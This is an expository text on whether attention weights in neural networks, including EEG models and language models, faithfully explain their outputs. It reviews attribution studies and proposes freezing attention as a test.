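Weighted length ignores direction, so two tokens can score highly even when their contributions cancel. Suppose three tokens add (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1) to a head's output. The third token has the smallest weighted length, but the first two cancel, so the output is just the third token's contribution, (0, 1).

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, correct for this by measuring how far each token pushes in the direction of the output *o*:

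$$c_j=\alpha_j\,\frac{\|f(x_j)\|}{\|o\|}\,\cos\bigl(o,f(x_j)\bigr)$$

These contributions sum to 1, and a negative one means that the token works against the output. In the example, the contributions are 0, 0 and 1. Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked the tokens in four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by several measures, set the values of the top-ranked tokens to zero, and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Zeroing the top-ranked tokens should do more damage when the ranking is better. Raw attention did worst, weighted length did better, and contribution weights did best at every removal rate. Cunningham and Muça Cirone excluded sinks from this comparison because deleting them does disproportionate damage. In their analysis, a sink's value points against the other tokens' values and so suppresses weak, scattered contributions, which means that the sink does more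 than absorb spare attention.

Contribution weights are still not a measure of reliance. The first token in the example has a contribution of 0, but removing it would leave the second with nothing to cancel it. All these measures also stop at the output of the attention layer, and later steps may ignore much of that output. The three-electrode model makes this plain. The figures are for a vigorous right-hand trial, except that accuracy covers all trials:

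| Electrode | Attention weight | Share of weighted length | Contribution weight | Accuracy lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.665 | 0.784 | 0.930 | 0 points |
| B | 0.245 | 0.173 | 0.056 | 0 points |
| C | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.014 | 25 points |

Each refinement makes A look more important, because A's value vector is large and dominates the head's output in both length and direction. Yet the classifier never uses the number that A supplies. A small value vector can show that a heavily attended token adds little, but a large weighted value vector does not show that the model's answer depends on the token.

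## Whether a shift in attention explains the output

Suppose a researcher adds noise to the electrodes over the motor areas, sees attention move to the electrodes around them, and finds that accuracy has hardly fallen. A natural explanation is that the model coped by switching to the neighbours. It rests on three premises:

1. An input's attention weight reflects how much that input contributes to the output.
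2. The output depends on the attention weights, so different weights would have produced a different output.
3. The shift that followed the perturbation is part of the reason why the output changed, or why it did not.

These premises can fail separately. In the three-electrode model, A has the largest weight but contributes nothing to the output, so the weights do not reflect contributions. The output still depends on A's weight, because B and C lose whatever attention A gains. Even when weights reflect contributions and the output depends on them, a particular shift may be too small to affect the answer, or may make the answer worse.

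Researchers have argued about the first two premises since 2019, initially using non-transformer text classifiers. Experiments that link a shift in attention to a change in the output are much rarer.

### Attention compared with gradients and deletion

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied a recurrent network called a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer passes a weighted sum of these vectors to a classifier. Each text therefore has one row of attention weights, whereas a transformer has many attention maps. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news, finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions.

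For each text, they ranked the words by attention and compared the result with two other rankings. One used gradients, and the other used the change in the output when they deleted a word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%. Where the table gives a range, it covers the two classes:

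| Task | Attention and gradients | Attention and deletion | Attention and gradients, simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The simpler network processes each word separately before the attention layer, and its attention agreed with gradients much better than the BiLSTM's did. Jain and Wallace suspect the agreement was weaker in the BiLSTM because that network mixes information between words before the attention layer. Abnar and Zuidema's results fit this explanation, because raw attention agreed well with blank-out only in the first layer of their transformer.

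Neither gradients nor deletion is a perfect standard, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge. Kendall's τ also counts pairs of unimportant words, whose order is more or less arbitrary. But that noise should weaken every comparison equally, and gradients and deletion agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. (The exception was a task about whether one sentence follows from another.)

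### Erasing attention weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They ignored any mixing before the attention layer and asked only whether attention correctly ranks the vectors that the layer receives. Their main networks predict the rating of a review or the topic of a question, with one attention layer over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences.

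The researchers set one sentence's attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and ran the classifier again. Without the rescaling, the combined vector would have shrunk towards zero, unlike the vectors the classifier was trained on. They did this separately for the sentence with the most attention and for a random one. On the four datasets, between 84% and 90% of the answers stayed the same under either erasure. Only erasing the top sentence changed the answer in 8% to 12% of texts, while only erasing the random one changed it in at most about 3%. Erasing the top sentence was therefore more likely to change the answer, but usually did not. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since several sentences of a question about sport can each reveal the topic.

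To test whole rankings, Serrano and Smith erased attention weights from the top down until the model's answer changed. A good ranking needs few erasures. Ranking by attention often did better than a random order. But in 10 of the 16 models that mixed information across words before attention, ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight needed fewer erasures than ranking by attention for more than half of the texts. Unlike the weight itself, the gradient takes account of what the weight multiplies. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, even within the layer that computes it.

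In a perturbation study, a rise in one electrode's attention weight is therefore weak evidence that the electrode now contributes more to the output. The evidence is stronger if the weight multiplied by its gradient also rises.

### Learning to predict the effect of removal

More recent work gets better results from attention by not treating a raw attention weight as a measure of how much an input contributes to the output. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* trains a small program to predict, from attention, how much a vision-language model relies on each region of an image. The paper uses four models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

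The program divides the image into regions of similar content. For each step of the reasoning, it records the average attention that each region receives in every head of every layer. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads gives 1,152 numbers per region. The program predicts the effect of removing a region as a weighted sum of these numbers, with one learned coefficient per head. To fit the coefficients, the researchers blocked 32 random sets of regions for each of 2,000 training examples, before softmax in every layer, and measured how much less probable the model's own text became.

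| Average for each of the four models | Rank correlation with actual effects | Fall in log-probability after blocking the top five regions |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.29–0.31 | 0.10–0.15 |
| Attention averaged over all heads | 0.40–0.41 | 0.29–0.35 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.69–0.71 | 0.84–0.91 |
| Trained predictor | 0.70–0.72 | 0.98–1.02 |

Random scores should not correlate with anything, but set size could explain their 0.3. If the comparison uses sets of regions, as the training does, larger sets will usually do more damage, and any positive scores will predict that. Averaged attention is only about 0.1 better than random scores, while the trained predictor is about 0.4 better. The attention maps evidently contain a good deal of information about reliance, but it is in particular heads, and averaging over all the heads loses most of it.

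The predictor works less well outside the conditions it was trained on. When it was trained on one kind of task and tested on another, its correlations were 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.70 to 0.74 when it was tested on the same kind. It was also trained only on examples that the model had answered correctly. When the model went on to answer incorrectly, the predictions became less accurate about a fifth of the way through the reasoning. Perturbation often causes wrong answers, so coefficients learned on clean inputs may give less accurate predictions on perturbed ones. Anyone who interprets a shift this way should also check the predictions against some removals from the perturbed inputs.

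### Electrodes ranked by channel attention

Tsuji, Ono and Futagami (2026), in *EEG-Based Emotion Estimation Model Integrating Structural and Time-Series Information*, provide evidence from EEG, although their attention module differs from a transformer's. Their network estimates people's emotions while they watch music videos, from 32 electrodes. It includes a channel-attention module, which computes one weight *a* per electrode and multiplies the electrode's signal *x* by a factor based on it:

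$$x_i'(t)=x_i(t)\,\bigl[(1-\beta)+\beta\,a_i\bigr]$$

The network learns β, which lies between 0 and 1. The weights come from a softmax over the electrodes, rescaled so that their average is 1. If β is 0.5, a weight of 3 doubles an electrode's signal, and a weight of 0 halves it.

Unlike self-attention, channel attention uses a single learned vector in place of the queries and produces one list of weights instead of a row for each token. Each weight strengthens or weakens one electrode's signal without mixing it with the others. The size of a weight therefore affects an electrode's influence more directly than it affects a token's influence in a transformer, where the value matrices and many other heads also contribute.

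Tsuji and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 32 people using all the electrodes, ranked the electrodes by their average weight on separate validation data, and then tested the models with only some of the electrodes kept. Keeping the highest-ranked electrodes gave better accuracy than keeping random ones, and keeping random ones gave better accuracy than keeping the lowest-ranked. This order held for every number of electrodes tested except four. Removing only the top-ranked electrode lowered accuracy sharply, while removing only the lowest-ranked one made little difference. The models stayed fixed after training, so these results are good evidence that the ranking tracks how much the models rely on each electrode.

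They also retrained the network on only the highest-ranked electrodes. With ten electrodes, it reached 80.35% accuracy, compared with 93.17% with all 32. This result supports the ranking less because they report no comparable accuracy for ten random electrodes.

The models may rely on something other than emotion. Tsuji and colleagues cut the recordings into three-second windows and shuffled them before dividing them into training and test data, so windows from the same video can appear in both. The important electrodes may partly be those that help a model recognise a particular recording. The ranking is also an average over unperturbed windows, so the experiment does not show whether a change in an electrode's weight on a noisy trial goes with a change in the model's reliance on it.

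### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace also tested whether the output depends on the attention weights. They kept a text's word vectors fixed and shuffled the weights among the words 100 times. The output often hardly changed, even when one word had held much of the attention. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found weights whose Jensen–Shannon divergence from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69.

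In one negative film review, the original attention was mainly on "waste". An alternative set of attention weights, mainly on "was", gave the same output. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible, so a map that highlights "waste" is misleading as an explanation. Hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception, because shuffling the attention weights there changed the output a great deal. A few words probably decide these cases, so the classifier needs them to keep their weight.

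Attention weights have little effect on the output when the vectors they multiply are similar, as they may be if the BiLSTM has encoded its prediction at every position. The experiment therefore shows that many outputs of these networks did not depend on the exact weights, but the result may not extend to networks whose vectors differ more.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) object in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the alternative weights came from a separate search for each text, so the network's own attention layer might never produce them. The classifier reduces a typical film review of 179 words to a single number, so unsurprisingly, many sets of weights give the same result.

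They therefore trained complete networks, which they call adversaries, to imitate an ordinary network's outputs while attending to different words. The training minimises

$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where *a* is the adversary, *b* is the ordinary network, *ŷ* is the output, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets how much different attention is worth. They also trained a version with equal weights on all words, to check whether the task needs attention at all. On two news tasks it scored within 0.01 of the ordinary network, so they set those tasks aside as useless for the dispute.

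A further test measured whether the weights pick out informative words. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weights from one network and used them, frozen, to train a simple network that processes each word without its context. The figures are F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses into one number with a maximum of 1. The last row gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the adversary's attention and the ordinary network's:

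| | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Simple network with ordinary weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network with equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network with adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
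| Divergence of adversary's attention | 0.646 | 0.576 | 0.623 | 0.615 |

On long film reviews, the adversary did as well as the ordinary network, although their attention barely overlapped. Yet the adversary's weights worked worse in the simple network than equal weights did, so it must have attended mainly to uninformative words. It could still answer correctly if its recurrent layers had already passed information about the review's verdict to those words. The ordinary network's weights worked well in the simple network on all four tasks.

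Both sides can therefore claim support from the table. Ordinary training tended to put attention on informative words, but a network can reach the same accuracy without doing so. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention can be manipulated, but argue that searching separately for each text made this look much easier than it is.

Retraining the ordinary network from eight random starting points produced much the same attention each time on short film reviews. On hospital notes for patients without diabetes, the attention varied widely. A large difference between two networks' attention on those notes is therefore normal and does not show that either was manipulated.

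Later work identified limits of the adversary test but did not replace it. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that an adversary with very different attention may have found a second valid explanation, and that nobody can tell whether it has without knowing which explanations the data allow. It also argues that making the adversary copy the original's mistakes pushes it towards similar attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the method on question answering and on inference between sentences, where the adversary failed to produce different attention. The weights may be harder to replace when the answer depends on one place in the text, though a failed search is weak evidence that no alternative exists.

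### Plausible and faithful explanations

Part of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. Jain and Wallace ask whether attention reveals why the model made its prediction. They argue that if very different weights give the same prediction, the original weights can't be the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter regard attention as one explanation among possible others. They accept that alternatives count against attention as a full account of how the model links inputs to outputs, but not against it as one reasonable account for a human reader.

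*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. Such arguments often confuse the two, but an explanation can be either without the other. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it, because people will believe it.

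In January 2025, Lopardo and colleagues described the debate as still unsettled. They give a simple example of attention that works but explains little. A one-layer transformer receives a string such as "DATAIAIAIA" and must output, for each letter, the number of times that letter occurs. Training can produce two very different solutions. In one, about 17% of the attention from each A goes to each of the five As, which looks like counting. In the other, about 40% of the attention from every letter goes to itself and about 7% to each of the others, whatever they are. A reader could not infer the task from this second pattern. Presumably the network combines information from all the letters, and a later step extracts the right count.

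Compensation is an especially plausible explanation because a person would also turn to the nearest working electrode. A map that shows attention moving there therefore looks like an explanation before anyone has tested it. Kadem and Zheng describe two tests of faithfulness that do not depend on how convincing a map looks. Removing the parts an explanation marks as important should harm performance substantially, and removing the parts it marks as unimportant should not. They add that both tests become ambiguous when parts are redundant.

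### Raising attention to chosen tokens

One can directly test whether a transformer's output depends on its attention weights by changing the scores before softmax and leaving everything else alone. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, did this with function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation). They raised these tokens' scores by up to 2 in every head and layer of four language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters.

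At the largest setting, attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% to 24%. Performance did not change in GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models. It seemed to get worse in the larger LLaMA model, which was tested with only two random samples of text. In OPT-1.3B, gains at some distances cancelled losses at others.

In another experiment, Dangal and Shakya inserted commas at clause boundaries, and the models' predictions deteriorated less over distances of 40 to 80 tokens. They conclude that function tokens contribute through the information in their vectors, and that the amount of attention these tokens receive mostly describes the process. The control inserted other words at random positions, so some of the benefit may come from the commas' positions.

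The null results are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the intervention moved little attention. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, which should raise the function tokens' share of attention from 30% to 76% in a row where they held 30%. The measured rise was far smaller, and Dangal and Shakya did not measure attention at the distances of 40 to 90 tokens where they report no effect on behaviour.

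Other interventions, such as Geva and colleagues' blocking of attention to the subject's name, show that the weights can matter a great deal. The output can thus depend heavily on some weights and hardly at all on others, and an average over many heads gives little information about which weights a shift has changed.

### The freezing test

To find out whether a shift in attention is part of the reason for a change in the output, one can prevent the shift and see what happens to the output. The test needs four runs of every trial:

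1. Run the clean input and save the attention weights of every head and layer.
2. Run the perturbed input and save its weights too.
3. Run the perturbed input again, but replace the weights after softmax with those saved from the clean run. The values still come from the perturbed input.
4. Run the clean input with the weights saved from the perturbed run.

Suppose accuracy is 80% on clean trials and 60% on perturbed ones. The third run shows what the shift did:

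| Accuracy on perturbed input with clean weights | Effect of the shift | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | +5 points | The shift helped, and without it the loss would have been 25 points instead of 20 |
| 60% | 0 | The shift made no difference to accuracy |
| 70% | −10 points | The shift hurt, and caused half of the loss |

The fourth run helps show whether a helpful shift was a response to the damage. If the clean input scores 74% with the perturbed weights, those weights help on the damaged input but hurt on the clean one, as one would expect if the shift compensated for the damage. If it scores 83%, the perturbed weights are better for both inputs, and the model's usual attention was not the best available.

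A small calculation shows what freezing removes. From the gradient that Lopardo and colleagues derive for a one-layer transformer, it follows that a small change to token *t* alters the output by about

$$\alpha_t\,\Delta r_t+\alpha_t\,(r_t-\bar r)\,d_t$$

Here *r* is the number the classifier computes from a token's value, *r̄* is the attention-weighted average of these numbers, and *d* is the change in the token's score. The first term is the effect of the changed content, and the second is the effect of the shift in attention. Freezing the attention weights leaves only the first term.

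In the three-electrode model, on a vigorous right-hand trial, the classifier reads 3 from B's value, and the weighted average is 0.91. Suppose noise lowers B's reading to 2.7 and its score by 0.2. B's attention weight is 0.245, so the changed content lowers the output by 0.245 × 0.3, or 0.07, and the shift in attention lowers it by 0.245 × 2.09 × 0.2, or 0.10. The exact total is 0.16, because the formula holds only for small changes. With frozen weights, the output would fall by less than half as much. The shift therefore caused most of the drop, although moving attention away from a noisy electrode sounds helpful.

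Jain and Wallace held attention fixed when they computed their gradients, so those gradients include only the first term. A word that influences the output mainly by drawing attention away from other words would score low on that measure.

Freezing can also show in which layers a shift affects the output. If accuracy changes only when the researcher freezes layers 7 to 12, the shifts in earlier layers did not matter by themselves. Before interpreting any difference, it is worth checking that a run using its own saved attention weights reproduces its original output exactly. If it does not, the code is wrong. It also helps to count the trials that changed in each direction. A gain of 5 points over 200 trials is 10 more correct answers, which is convincing if 10 trials improved and none got worse, but could easily be chance if 30 improved and 20 got worse.

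### Freezing after a removal

Noise and zero-padding keep every token in place, so the saved weights fit both inputs, but removing a token breaks this match. If B is removed, the remaining clean weights, 0.665 for A and 0.090 for C, sum to only 0.755. Using them unchanged gives a reading of 0.18. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.24, the same reading as in the ordinary run without B, because no score changed in that model.

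If the weights are left unscaled, the test counts renormalisation as part of the shift and also shrinks the head's output. Serrano and Smith rescaled the weights to avoid this shrinkage. Rescaling also isolates the effect of changes in the scores. A claim that the model compensated for a missing electrode needs the rescaled version, because renormalisation happens whether or not the scores change.

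When the perturbation removes token B, the perturbed attention maps have no weight for B, so running the clean input with those weights would only repeat the removal. One can instead give B its clean weight in every row and divide the rest among the other tokens in the proportions of the perturbed map. B's own row must keep its clean weights because it has no perturbed version.

### Mismatched weights and their controls

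Freezing the attention weights puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, with attention computed for one input and values computed from another. Accuracy may fall because this combination is unusual, and the fall will look as if the original shift in attention had helped. Spoofing causes the same problem, but in the input rather than inside the network.

For noise, a simple control is to add new noise of the same strength to the same trial, save the attention weights, and use them for the first noisy version. These weights are adapted to the same kind of damage but do not match this input. If they lower accuracy from 60% to 56%, mismatch alone accounts for about 4 points, so a fall to 55% with the clean weights is hardly evidence that the shift in attention matters. Zero-padding has no random part, so its control has to be weaker, such as using the weights from another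 trial of the same class with the same electrodes silenced.

A rise in accuracy is more trustworthy evidence than a fall. Mismatched combinations usually lower accuracy, so if it rises from 60% to 70% with the clean attention weights, mismatch is an unlikely cause and the attention shift itself probably hurt accuracy.

Freezing also holds only the attention constant, so the feed-forward networks still receive perturbed vectors and may repair some of the damage, as later parts of language models do when researchers disable a head. Even if accuracy is the same with and without the shift, the model may have compensated in another way.

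### Published uses of frozen attention

Language models' word predictions match human reading times increasingly well early in training, and then the match often declines. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) asked whether particular attention heads cause the decline. They kept the weights frozen, disabled heads one at a time, and measured the match again.

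They disabled heads in two ways. In full ablation, they set a head's output to zero and let the later layers compute new attention weights. In pattern-preserving ablation, they recorded all the attention weights in an intact run, then disabled the head and made the other heads use the recorded weights. They report that the two methods gave similar results, so the later heads' shifts in attention seem to have contributed little to the effect on reading times.

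That conclusion applies less broadly than it sounds. Some of the models tested had only one layer, so the two methods had to agree because there was no later attention to shift. The experiments also perturbed a head rather than an input, and a model's fit to reading times may respond differently from its accuracy.

The other experiments that hold attention or content fixed do only part of the test. Value zeroing removes one token's content while keeping a layer's attention weights. Jain and Wallace's shuffling keeps the content but replaces the weights with random ones, rather than with weights from a perturbed run. Applied to REVE, the full test would rerun the trials with noise over the motor areas, using the attention weights from the clean recordings. If accuracy stayed the same, any shift of attention to the neighbouring electrodes would not explain why the model still worked.
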